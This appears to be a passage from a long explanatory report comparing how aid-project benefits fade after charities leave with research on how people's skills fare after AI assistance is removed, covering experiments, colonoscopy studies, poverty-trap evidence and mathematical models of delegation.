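Kenya's health volunteers generally remembered their training after the aid projects closed, but by the follow-up they were doing very little. The charities had trained them to weigh children and advise mothers, and hoped that the health ministry would supervise them afterwards. Some officials didn't know about this plan, and the ministry lacked the money and staff to carry it out. The volunteers could not replace their scales and growth charts or get further training. Mothers had less reason to see them once the food rations ended, and the volunteers lost interest in working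 unpaid. *Sustaining Development* (Coates, Kegode and colleagues, 2016), the study's volume on Kenya, estimates how far their hours fell, but the estimate relies on memory because the volunteers were asked in 2011 about work they had done before the projects closed in 2008.

In India, community health workers paid by the government kept working when they had proper supervision. Those paid for specific results, such as immunisations, performed more consistently than those on a fixed salary.

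Model farmers in Honduras, whom the charities had trained to teach their neighbours, also kept using the skills that improved their own harvests, but most stopped teaching, which mainly helped other people. The charities had given them free seeds and other supplies in return for teaching. Two years after the supplies ended, only 1 of 36 former model farmers in World Vision's area was still teaching, compared with 22 of 73 in Save the Children's. Those the researchers interviewed said they still used the methods on their own land, and visits to their farms confirmed it.

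The four conditions fit these cases well, but the fit may overstate how well they predict what lasts, because Rogers and Coates developed them from early interviews and then tested them on the same 12 projects. Once an activity has failed, an evaluator can usually name something it lacked. A stronger test would be to rate new projects on the four conditions at closure, predict which activities will last, and check some years later.

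### Does free help weaken later effort?

Rogers and Coates argue that free help often makes results less likely to last, because people come to expect it and won't pay or work for the same thing later. Attendance at growth monitoring is one of their main examples. It fell from 91 to 64 per cent in ADRA's part of Kenya after food rations ended, and it also fell in all three Honduran projects. In Bolivia, where the government began paying mothers who attended health clinics at about the time the rations stopped, attendance generally held up better, and in CARE's area it rose from 89 to 92 per cent.

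These figures show that many mothers came partly for the food. They don't show that free food made mothers less willing to attend than if it had never been offered, because that would require a comparison with places where growth monitoring never included food. The simpler explanation in Tufts Now's *How do development projects succeed after the organizers go home?* is that mothers now had to spend the time getting food in other ways.

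In an experiment in Kenya, published in 2014, the economist Pascaline Dupas tested whether free or subsidized help makes people less willing to pay later. She offered households a new kind of mosquito net at randomly set prices, some of them zero, and a year later offered them all another net at a single price. The earlier subsidy made people more willing to pay for the second net. Dupas found that they had learned the value of the nets by using them, and she found no sign that the low first price put them off paying more.

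Most families in Busia, by contrast, stopped taking deworming drugs once there was a fee. Free use had probably shown them less benefit, since deworming mostly helps other people, while a family that sleeps under a net can notice fewer bites and perhaps fewer fevers. Some of CARE's farmers in Kenya behaved more like the families with nets. They received free supplies while they tried new crops, saw their yields and incomes rise, and then bought the supplies themselves.

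Another comparison from Kenya better supports the warning about free help. ADRA trained animal health workers who charged from the start, and they kept their customers after the project closed. The farm advisers it trained worked for free until closure, then tried to charge, and served far fewer households. Rogers and Coates think farmers had got used to free advice. But the farmers also felt that the advisers had nothing new left to tell them, and the value of treating a sick goat is easier to see than the value of advice. These differences between the services may have mattered more than when the fees began.

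ADRA's free transport in Honduras could also do harm by depriving farmers of practice. After it ended, farmers complained that transport cost too much, but they had also never had to find a lorry, agree a price or gather enough produce to fill it. Charging them for ADRA's lorry would not have given them that experience. The evidence gives more reason to worry about help that removes practice than about help that is free. If the same is true of AI, which is an inference, charging for it would do little to protect people's skills as long as they still left the work to it.

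### Four questions about people who use AI

By analogy, an employer can turn the four conditions into questions about a person or team that uses AI.

The question about resources is whether the team would have enough time, people and materials to do the work without AI. Suppose an insurance office cuts its claims staff from ten to six after it starts using AI. The remaining six may be excellent at assessing claims and still fall weeks behind if the system fails. Testing each of them on a single claim would not reveal that the office has too few staff.

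To judge capacity, the employer needs to know whether the team can do every part of the job, including the parts AI has always handled. Honduras's water committees managed budgets and repairs well but had never arranged a water test. Similarly, a group of analysts might write good reports without AI but find that nobody remembers how to check the figures. The team also needs a way to keep its skills current and to train new colleagues, who may never have done the job without AI.

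Motivation depends on having a reason to keep practising. A translator who wants to improve may do some work without AI, but one who is paid by the page loses money by working more slowly. An employer that wants the translator to stay in practice will probably have to pay for the time. The translator will also have few chances to practise on real jobs if customers won't wait longer or accept a slightly worse result.

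The last question is who the team would turn to if it got stuck, and whether they could help. Kenya's charities relied on a health ministry that had too little money and, in some places, did not know what the charities expected of it. A small clinic that plans to ask a larger hospital for second opinions during an AI outage should check that the hospital has agreed, has doctors to spare, and doesn't depend on the same AI system.

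## What people can do after AI help is removed

Rogers and Coates had no control group for their aid projects, but researchers who study AI can set one up fairly cheaply. They can give AI to a random half of a group, take it away, and then set everyone the same task.

### The removal test

A removal test compares people who had AI and lost it with people who never had it. Both groups do the same task without AI.

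In an invented example, two groups of trainees each start by getting 50 of 100 problems right. One group practises alone and reaches 60. The other practises with AI and gets 80 right with it on, but 55 once it is off. The fall from 80 to 55 shows only how much of the work the AI was doing. The AI group did learn something, because its score without AI rose from 50 to 55. The removal test compares that 55 with the other group's 60, which shows that the AI group learned less than it would have by practising alone.

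Nobody in this example has lost a skill, because the second group did not end up below 50. A researcher needs both a starting score and a comparison group to tell deskilling from slower learning, and many studies have only one.

### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey performed after AI help was removed. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some pupils practised without AI, some with an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer. Each session ended with a test that everyone took without AI.

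KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the open chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17 per cent lower on the tests. Pupils with the tutor version solved 127 per cent more practice problems, but their test scores matched those of pupils who had practised without AI.

The tutor therefore did no harm, but pupils who used it showed no extra learning on the tests, even though they had got more than twice as many practice problems right. A school that looked only at practice scores would have thought both kinds of AI a great success, and asking the pupils would not have corrected the mistake. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the business school where Hamsa Bastani works, reports that pupils who used AI, even the high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned.

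These pupils were still learning the topics, so the open chatbot probably kept them from gaining a skill rather than taking away one they had. The experiment covers six hours of lessons at one school, so it can't show what happens to a pupil who practises this way for years.

### How much of the loss is giving up?

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults online for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, people worked through fraction problems that got steadily harder. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve problems. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend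 on their answers.

The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. The table shows how people did on the last three questions, which everyone answered without AI.

| | Correct, AI removed | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
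| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more people who were weak at math in the AI group. In the second experiment, they selected people with a short test before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

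Skipped questions make up about half of the gap in each experiment, although the difference in skipping in the second could be due to chance. The AI group probably did worse because they had missed a dozen rounds of practice, and because some of them didn't feel like working once the help was gone. A quarter of an hour with a chatbot can hardly make an adult forget fractions. An accountant who can't skip a client's tax return might therefore do less badly when AI help is removed.

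Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people gave up. People who have just watched AI finish a problem in seconds may find unaided work unbearably slow. They may also never find out what they can do alone, and so lose heart sooner. The experiments did not test either explanation. Annoyance at losing the AI could be a third. In the second experiment, the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but it held only three worked solutions they had already seen, so they lost much less.

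How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with access said they had mainly used it to get answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had AI.

People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results don't show that hints are safe and answers are harmful. Those who had access and ignored it got 89 per cent right, far more than the comparison group. They can't have learned anything from an assistant they didn't use, so they were probably keener or better at fractions to begin with, in ways that three easy questions at the start didn't pick up. Likewise, the people who asked for answers may have been less keen from the start.

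### Programmers and puzzle solvers

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that AI help could weaken programmers' grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, according to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026). Some ways of using AI kept programmers mentally engaged and preserved learning. Liu and colleagues count the study among those with small samples. If the result holds, it challenges the view that people should move from writing code to checking it, since checking code involves reading and debugging it.

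Wu and colleagues tested whether the price of help changes how much people learn. They gave 124 American graduates puzzles in which five clues fixed the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then under one of three conditions for twenty minutes, and then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could pay from their bonus to have a simulated AI reveal the correct place of one object, which cost 1.5 cents in one group and 2.7 cents in the other.

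People made about twice as many requests at the lower price, an average of 6.7 compared with 3.3. This is weak evidence because the numbers varied so much between people. All three groups were equally accurate in the final round, but people who had paid the lower price took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had paid more and 92 for those who had no AI.

All three groups improved. Between the first and last rounds, the group without AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, and the group with cheap AI gained 1.32. The evidence for this difference is again weak, but the pattern matches the invented trainees, who learned more slowly and lost no skill. Participants also earned money for correct answers, which may be why their accuracy held up better than in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

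People who spent longer thinking before asking for help improved slightly more, but the number of requests they made did not predict improvement. An extra minute of independent work was associated with about 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers later. People who like puzzles may both think for longer and learn more, so the extra minute may not be the cause.

The aid evidence suggested that charging for AI would do little for people's skills if they still left the work to it. But these puzzles suggest that a charge for each request may make people try a problem first, whereas someone with a monthly subscription pays nothing extra to ask.

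### Colonoscopy

The AI used in colonoscopy marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres adopted it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before and 145 of 648 after. It gives an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

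Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Critics have noted differences between patients, and a change of season could also have caused some of the fall, since the study had no group of doctors who never got AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the study did not report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent looking as they drew the instrument out. If doctors had started to hurry, they would have found less even if their skill had not changed.

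Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that the Polish doctors might have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. A test of detection alone would miss any improvement there, but they reported no measurements of it. Another letter cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to show them where to look. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had meant to generate a hypothesis and that better trials should test it.

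*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports one such trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues in Kraków compared three beginners who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. They looked at the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor did alone, without AI, after training. The table compares the three studies, using only figures from examinations without AI.

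| | Number of doctors | Detection rate for comparison | Detection rate after using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 19 | 28.4% (before AI) | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 6 | 28.3% (before AI) | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 7 | 31.9% (before AI) | 36.3% |
| Poland, newly trained | 6 | 30.3% (trained without AI) | 35.5% |

The Norwegian figures are for polyps judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres, and the Polish figures are for adenomas confirmed in the laboratory, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

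Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group after the AI was removed. But for the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty includes a detection rate as low as roughly 23 per cent, which would be a fall almost as large as the one in Poland. These doctors had also gained nothing from the AI while they had it. If they mostly ignored it, they were unlikely to lose the habit of looking for themselves.

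The less experienced Norwegian doctors benefited from AI while they had it, and their detection rate rose to 39.5 per cent. Afterwards the rate was 36.3 per cent, still higher than before they had AI, but the three doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did 71 per cent of the examinations in the last phase, up from 41 per cent in the first. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the group did about as well as before it had AI. They did not adjust for the patients, who were older by then and so more likely to have polyps. The result is also very uncertain because three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

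That phase came on average seventeen months after the first, and early-career doctors might have been expected to improve in that time. The AI could have limited that improvement without lowering their score, and the trial can't rule this out because it had no comparison group. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies, so there may have been little improvement for the AI to limit.

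The Polish and Norwegian results may differ partly because of when the tests took place. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it with other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once AI is gone. If so, the effect would be worst during a short interruption, such as a morning when a hospital's AI is off.

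The Kraków study suggests that training with AI has a lasting benefit. Orzeszko and colleagues think that frequent alerts during training taught the doctors to inspect the bowel more carefully, roughly the opposite of what the eye-tracking experiment implies. The doctors who trained with AI did take about a minute longer over each examination, although more than a third of the times were missing. But the evidence is weaker than the total of 6,000 patients suggests, because the study compares only three doctors with three others and did not assign them at random. One or two gifted trainees could account for the difference.

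A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI held steady. Throughout the study, doctors used AI for some patients and not for others. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team concedes that this makes it hard to separate AI's direct effect from any skill the doctors learned from it, and that only large, long studies can settle the matter for patients.

### Customer service during outages

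Some of the best evidence that people can keep what they learn from AI comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied customer service agents whose AI system suggested what to say. According to *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the system had learned from successful conversations, so it passed the best agents' habits on to beginners. Agents in the top fifth gained almost nothing, and customers sometimes rated their conversations slightly lower.

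The system sometimes failed without warning. During these outages, agents who had been using it still did better than agents who had never had it. The outages were an unplanned test of removing AI help, with real customers and agents whose jobs depended on the results. They represent ordinary work better than a test in which people solve three fraction problems for a flat fee.

The outage comparison is only as reliable as the match between agents who had the system and agents who didn't. Agents can also probably get through an outage on what they remember from the day before, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do six months after losing the system.

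### What separates the gains from the losses

Experience alone does not explain these results. Among people still learning, the customer service agents and the Kraków trainees did better for having used AI, the Turkish pupils with the open chatbot did worse, and the Norwegian doctors showed no clear change. Experienced doctors got worse in Poland but not in Norway. Experience probably matters mostly because it affects how much someone has left to learn. A new agent could learn a lot from the best agents' replies, while the best agents saw replies much like their own.

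The evidence better supports the view that how people perform after AI help is removed depends on whether the AI gave answers or guidance. The strongest support is the Turkish experiment, in which a chatbot that gave answers lowered test scores and one that gave hints did not. Comparisons of people who asked for hints with people who asked for answers, and of people who thought for longer or shorter before asking, point the same way, but keen people may be more likely to ask for hints or think for longer.

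The customer service agents look like an exception, since a suggested reply is a kind of answer. One conjecture is that they could reuse the replies. An agent who reads a good way to calm an angry customer can try it on the next one, while someone who copies "one half" from a chatbot has learned nothing to use on the next fraction problem. Agents also had to judge whether a suggestion suited the conversation, which is a form of practice.

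The same idea may help explain why the three colonoscopy studies had different results with essentially the same kind of tool. A doctor who searches first learns from seeing the AI mark a polyp they missed, but one who waits for the mark gets no practice at searching. None of the studies recorded which their doctors did.

What researchers find also depends on which skills they test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose failures. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite a different study in which pilots' manual skills had declined. A test of only one kind of skill could miss a loss in the other.

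Long use of AI does not always lead to a loss of ability. The online experiments found a loss within fifteen minutes, while Okumura and colleagues found none over three years. The delay before the test may matter more than the length of use, and a month-long study of fake news suggests how. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked 67 people to judge whether news items were real. In each of three sessions, held two weeks apart, people first judged some items alone, then discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, then judged new items alone.

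The AI raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were talking to it. In the last session, their accuracy on new items straight after the conversation was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they took more fake items to be real. But at the start of the last session, two weeks after they had last used the AI, their accuracy was only 6.8 points below where it began, a difference that could be chance. So people seem to have recovered at least partly between sessions, and some of the 15.3-point drop may have been tiredness at the end of a long task.

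Everyone in the study used the AI, so the results cannot show how people would have done without it. Some losses seem to last longer. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI still did worse later.

### What nobody has measured

Most studies that take AI away test people soon afterwards, much as aid projects survey people when the project ends. Those surveys were a poor guide to what lasted. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after removing the AI, and the Turkish pupils took each test straight after practising. None of these studies took AI away from people who had relied on it for years and then tested them again years later.

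There is also no large randomised trial of what professionals can do without AI after months of working with it. Medicine is probably closest to having one. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps less experienced doctors while they are using it. It lists the effect on their later unaided work as the first question for research to answer.

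These studies also don't measure how quickly people recover a skill. Suppose two doctors' detection rates both fall by six percentage points when AI is removed, but one returns to normal after two weeks without it and the other never does. Both doctors would score the same if tested on the first day. The first doctor's hospital needs only a short refresher course and someone to cover in the meantime, while the second's may have to make sure its doctors regularly practise without AI.

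The comparison group will probably become the hardest part to arrange. As AI spreads, there will be fewer working doctors, programmers and agents who have never used it, and those who remain may be unusual in other ways. An employer about to introduce AI can still record how well its staff do without it and give it to some teams a few months before others. If it does neither, then once everyone has AI it can measure what its staff can do alone but will have little to compare the result with.

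## When temporary help has lasting effects

Researchers who took AI away from people mostly tested them within minutes or months, while economists have followed very poor families for as long as eleven years after a single period of help. Some of these economists argue that the benefits last only if the help moves a family past a threshold, beyond which it can keep progressing on its own. Researchers have recently used mathematical models to make a similar claim about skill and AI.

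### How a threshold works

Suppose a family could live well by selling milk, but it has no cow and no cart to get the milk to market. Nobody will lend it money, and it earns too little from casual farm work to save. Economists call this a poverty trap. If a charity gives the family two chickens, the family will probably sell them in the next bad month. But if the gift is a cow and a cart, the family can earn enough to save and to replace the cow when it dies.

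Economists look for a poverty trap by plotting what each family owns now against what it owns a few years later. Without a trap, families drift back to their usual level of assets whether they start above or below it, so the effect of a gift fades. With a trap, the curve is S-shaped, with a threshold in the middle. Families just above the threshold gain assets and families just below it lose them, so a small initial difference grows into a large one.

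### Ten years in West Bengal

In 2007 the Indian charity Bandhan began a programme for the poorest households in 120 hamlets in West Bengal, using a design by BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity. It randomly chose 514 of 978 eligible households and offered each an asset, usually livestock, such as two cows or four goats. The offer also included a small weekly allowance for 30 to 40 weeks and 18 months of weekly visits, with training in how to earn money from the asset. After the visits ended, Bandhan had no contact with the households, except for a few that later took out loans.

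Banerjee, Duflo and Sharma (2020), in *Long-term Effects of the Targeting the Ultra Poor Program*, followed both groups for ten years. The table gives their averages in US dollars, adjusted for local prices.

| Time since the transfer | Daily consumption per person, no offer | Daily consumption per person, offered help | Monthly household income, no offer | Monthly household income, offered help |
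|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | $1.80 | $2.00 | $144 | $170 |
| 3 years | $2.20 | $2.50 | $271 | $313 |
| 7 years | $2.40 | $3.10 | $412 | $617 |
| 10 years | $2.90 | $3.53 | $497 | $680 |

Only 266 of the 514 households accepted the offer, and the averages in the table include those that refused, so the households that accepted probably gained about twice as much as those averages. The programme cost $2,163 per household, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that its benefits were worth 3.8 times its cost by the tenth year.

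Most of the later gains came from small businesses and wages rather than from the animals. After seven years, the households offered help earned $27 a month more than the others from livestock, $68 more from small businesses and at least $76 more from wages. After ten years, their migrant workers were staying away longer and travelling beyond Kolkata, the nearest big city, to places where they earned more. Opportunities for paid work had grown for everyone, but these households were better able to use them, perhaps because they could afford the journey.

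Banerjee and colleagues think this pattern fits an escape from a poverty trap but does not prove one. The households without an offer also more than doubled their consumption from $1.35 a day, so most of them can't have been completely stuck, and they may still catch up with the households that received one.

### The disputed threshold in Bangladesh

In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues tried to locate the threshold. In 2007 BRAC gave more than 3,000 very poor households in rural Bangladesh an asset worth about 9,000 taka, nearly always a cow. The researchers added the local price of a cow to the value of what each household already owned and followed the households for eleven years.

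Households that started with less than 9,309 taka tended to lose assets over the first four years, while those that started with more tended to gain. The gap between the two groups then widened. A typical cow cost 9,000 taka, so whether the gift had a lasting effect seemed to depend on a few hundred taka of other property. If that is right, a fairly generous programme can fail because it gives slightly too little.

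Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, dispute the result. They looked for a threshold in seven similar programmes and found no convincing sign of one, though they accept that they could have missed one with their data. They also give two reasons to doubt the threshold in Bangladesh.

The threshold Balboni and colleagues found depends on how they averaged households' assets. They averaged logarithms, and since zero has no logarithm, they in effect added 1,000 taka to every household's assets first. Suppose four households start with 10,000 taka each, and then one loses everything while the other three double their wealth. Their average wealth rises to 15,000 taka, but the average of the logarithms falls if the researcher adds 1,000 taka to each household and rises if the researcher adds 10,000. When Karlan and colleagues tried other amounts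 in the Bangladesh data, the threshold disappeared. Measured in taka rather than logarithms, households at every starting level gained on average.

Their other reason is that cow prices varied by area. Nearly half the households lived where a cow alone was worth more than 9,309 taka, which put them above that level even if they owned nothing else. The apparent benefit of owning slightly more might therefore come from living where cows are expensive, perhaps because cows earn more there. The S-shape disappeared within both the high-price and the low-price areas.

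Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) responded in May with a research agenda, also titled *Why do people stay poor?*, which focuses on differences between households. In their original study, households that saved more or had better earning prospects seemed to need less of a push. Karlan and colleagues also think that some households surely face a threshold, but they doubt that anyone can show a single threshold for a whole population.

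Both teams find that the Bangladesh programme made households better off on average, so the evidence that short programmes can have lasting benefits is much stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold. In the West Bengal trial, for example, Karlan and colleagues report that households owned fewer productive assets after about three years than just after the transfer, whatever they had started with. But they were still consuming more than their neighbours seven years later.

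### When other people catch up

A similar programme in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, mostly gave families a head start. Barker, Karlan and colleagues (2023), in *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia*, studied 925 households that entered a public lottery. The winners got about $270 worth of livestock, bees or goods to trade, plus two years of coaching. They consumed 18 per cent more per person than the losers after three years, but only 9 per cent more after seven years. Their lead in total assets shrank by more than half.

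After seven years, the winners were eating better and their livestock was worth about as much as it had been after three. But the losers had improved faster. The share of them with enough food every day rose from 34 per cent before the lottery to 83 per cent seven years after it. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2020), in *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty*, found a similar pattern in Uganda, where grants of $400 raised young people's earnings by 38 per cent after four years but had no effect on earnings after nine.

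AI training could follow the same course. If trainees who learned with AI are ahead after six months but level with the other trainees after two years, they may not have lost any skill. The AI may have helped them reach that level sooner, which is still a benefit. An employer that kept testing only the AI group would see steady scores and wouldn't learn that the other trainees had caught up.

### A threshold in skill

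Skill could have a threshold for a different reason. People who do a task well have little reason to hand it to AI, so they keep practising. People who do it badly hand over more of it, practise less and get worse. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn this idea into two equations with five symbols:

- θ (theta) is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible performance.
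- p is delegation, from 0 to 1.
- θₐ is the AI's skill, on the same scale as the person's.
- Δ (delta) is the strength of decay, meaning how much skill fades through delegated tasks compared with how much it grows through practice.
- κ (kappa) is how quickly people change how much they delegate.

The equation for skill is:

rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The learning term in the square brackets, (1 − p)(1 − θ), is larger when people do more tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The forgetting term, Δpθ, is larger when people delegate more and have more skill to lose. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either end.

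The equation for delegation is:

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

Here (1 − θ)² measures how badly the person does alone, and (1 − θₐ)² measures how badly the AI does. Delegation rises while the AI is better than the person and falls once the person is better.

If an employer fixes delegation, only the skill equation matters, and skill settles where learning balances forgetting:

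θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

With a decay strength of 2, skill settles at 0.67 if people delegate 20 per cent of tasks, 0.33 if they delegate 50 per cent and 0.11 if they delegate 80 per cent. The starting level does not affect where skill settles, so an intensive course beforehand would have no lasting effect.

If people can choose how much to delegate, there are two stable outcomes: either skill rises to 1 and delegation falls to 0, or skill falls to 0 and delegation rises to 1. Which one a person reaches depends on where they start, and a more skilled person can start with more delegation and still reach full skill.

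One point on the boundary, the tipping point, is easy to calculate. Skill and delegation stay constant there, but almost any small disturbance moves them towards one of the two outcomes. At the tipping point, the person's skill equals the AI's, and delegation is (1 − θₐ) / (1 − θₐ + Δθₐ). With decay strength 2 and AI skill 0.5, the tipping point is at skill 0.5 and delegation 0.33. If AI skill rises to 0.8, the tipping point moves to skill 0.8 and delegation 0.11.

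The rest of the boundary also depends on κ. Solving the equations numerically with κ at 3, the paper's default, gives these values.

| Person's skill | Highest safe delegation, AI skill 0.5 | Highest safe delegation, AI skill 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.11 |

Someone with skill 0.6 who delegates 30 per cent of tasks to the weaker AI will get slightly worse at first, then improve as they delegate less. With the stronger AI, the same person will eventually lose the skill.

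These numbers illustrate a possible pattern and don't come from measurements of people. Huang and Vishnoi chose the values of Δ and κ to show how the equations behave. Their model, which they describe as stylised, is harsh in some respects, since an adult who stops doing fractions does not forget them completely. The bad outcome becomes milder when they let people learn from the AI's output. If that learning is as strong as the decay, someone who delegates everything to an AI with skill 0.8 ends up at 0.4 instead of 0.

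### When to withdraw help

In the basic model AI teaches nothing, so the equivalent of BRAC's cow is a period of practice without AI. Suppose a junior analyst has skill 0.4, delegates 30 per cent of tasks and works with an AI of skill 0.5. The highest safe delegation at that skill is 24 per cent. The analyst is improving for now, but is also delegating more and more, and will eventually get worse. The employer switches the AI off for a while and then switches it back on, and the analyst returns to delegating 30 per cent.

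If skill has reached only 0.45 by the end of the break, the highest safe delegation is 0.29, and the analyst will eventually lose those gains. If it has reached 0.5, the limit is 0.33, and the analyst will keep improving with the AI available. An employer should therefore base the length of the break on the analyst's skill at the end of it, and leave some margin because nobody knows where a real boundary lies. Delegating less could work as well as raising skill. An analyst who came back at skill 0.4 but delegated only 20 per cent of tasks would also be within the safe limit.

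For a complete beginner who can learn from AI, the order might be reversed. In the milder version of the model, a beginner who delegates everything still improves until skill reaches 0.4. Continuing to delegate beyond that level would lower skill, so 0.4 would be a reasonable point to start withdrawing the AI.

An employer can't tell from the AI's output when that time has come. Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts out less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first, but will eventually do worse than if they had practised alone. In their simulations, a more capable AI can make the early advantage last much longer, so an employer that waited for results to fall might act only after much of the skill had gone. Relearning would then take longer, because skill in their model grows slowly when there is little of it. Without the AI, raising skill from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about twice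 as long as raising it from 0.3 to 0.5. The model doesn't account for prior expertise, and real experts who are out of practice would probably recover faster than beginners.

An employer also can't assume that the benefits of a successful break will last. If a new AI with skill 0.8 replaces the old one, the analyst who came back with skill 0.5 is now far over the limit of 0.03. A family in Bangladesh that has bought its cart faces nothing similar. One remedy in the model is to make delegation less attractive. The stronger AI's error is 0.04 and the weaker one's is 0.25, so a penalty of 0.21 per delegated task, on the same scale, would make people treat the stronger AI like the weaker one.

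The most doubtful assumption is that anyone can become perfect with practice, and therefore better than any imperfect AI. If the AI is better than a person can ever become, delegation in the second equation never stops rising, and only the low-skill outcome remains. This is probably the more realistic case for a growing number of tasks. No temporary break, however long, would then have a lasting effect. To preserve the skill, the employer would have to limit delegation permanently, much as the schools in Busia need deworming drugs every year.

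### How much practice is enough?

Park, Kim and Han (2026) estimate what a permanent limit would achieve in *The enrichment paradox*. In their model, too, skill grows with practice and fades with delegation, and people delegate more when others do. The model has two stable outcomes as long as the AI is imperfect. In their simulations, average skill stays above 0.8 until the AI's capability reaches 0.8, then falls to 0.59 at a capability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.9.

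They conclude that people who do 20 per cent of tasks without AI keep most of their skill. In their main simulation result, skill ends 92 per cent higher with this rule than without it, which is easy to misread as people keeping 92 per cent of their skill. A final skill level of 0.4 without the rule would become 0.77 with it, but a level of 0.1 would become only 0.19.

The table uses each paper's skill equation to calculate where skill settles when people do 20 per cent of their work unaided and delegate the rest. The result depends mostly on how strong forgetting is relative to learning. In Huang and Vishnoi's model with decay strength 2, skill settles at 0.11.

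| Forgetting relative to learning | Huang and Vishnoi | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.11 | below 0.01 |

The 20 per cent rule depends on how fast a skill fades, since a fifth of the work is plenty if it fades slowly but far too little if it fades fast. The estimates of forgetting behind the rule are weak. Park and colleagues took several of them from a single result each, including the Turkish pupils' lower test scores and the disputed fall in the Polish doctors' detection rate. The pupils had learned less than their classmates, which is different from forgetting. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one number to one result can't test a model.

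They also fitted the model to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The model matched the scores closely, but many other things changed in those countries' schools between 2003 and 2022. The fitted rate of forgetting is about 0.3 relative to learning. At that rate, their own equation leaves skill at about 0.04 when people do a fifth of the work unaided, so they would keep far less than most of their skill.

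### When more AI help lowers output

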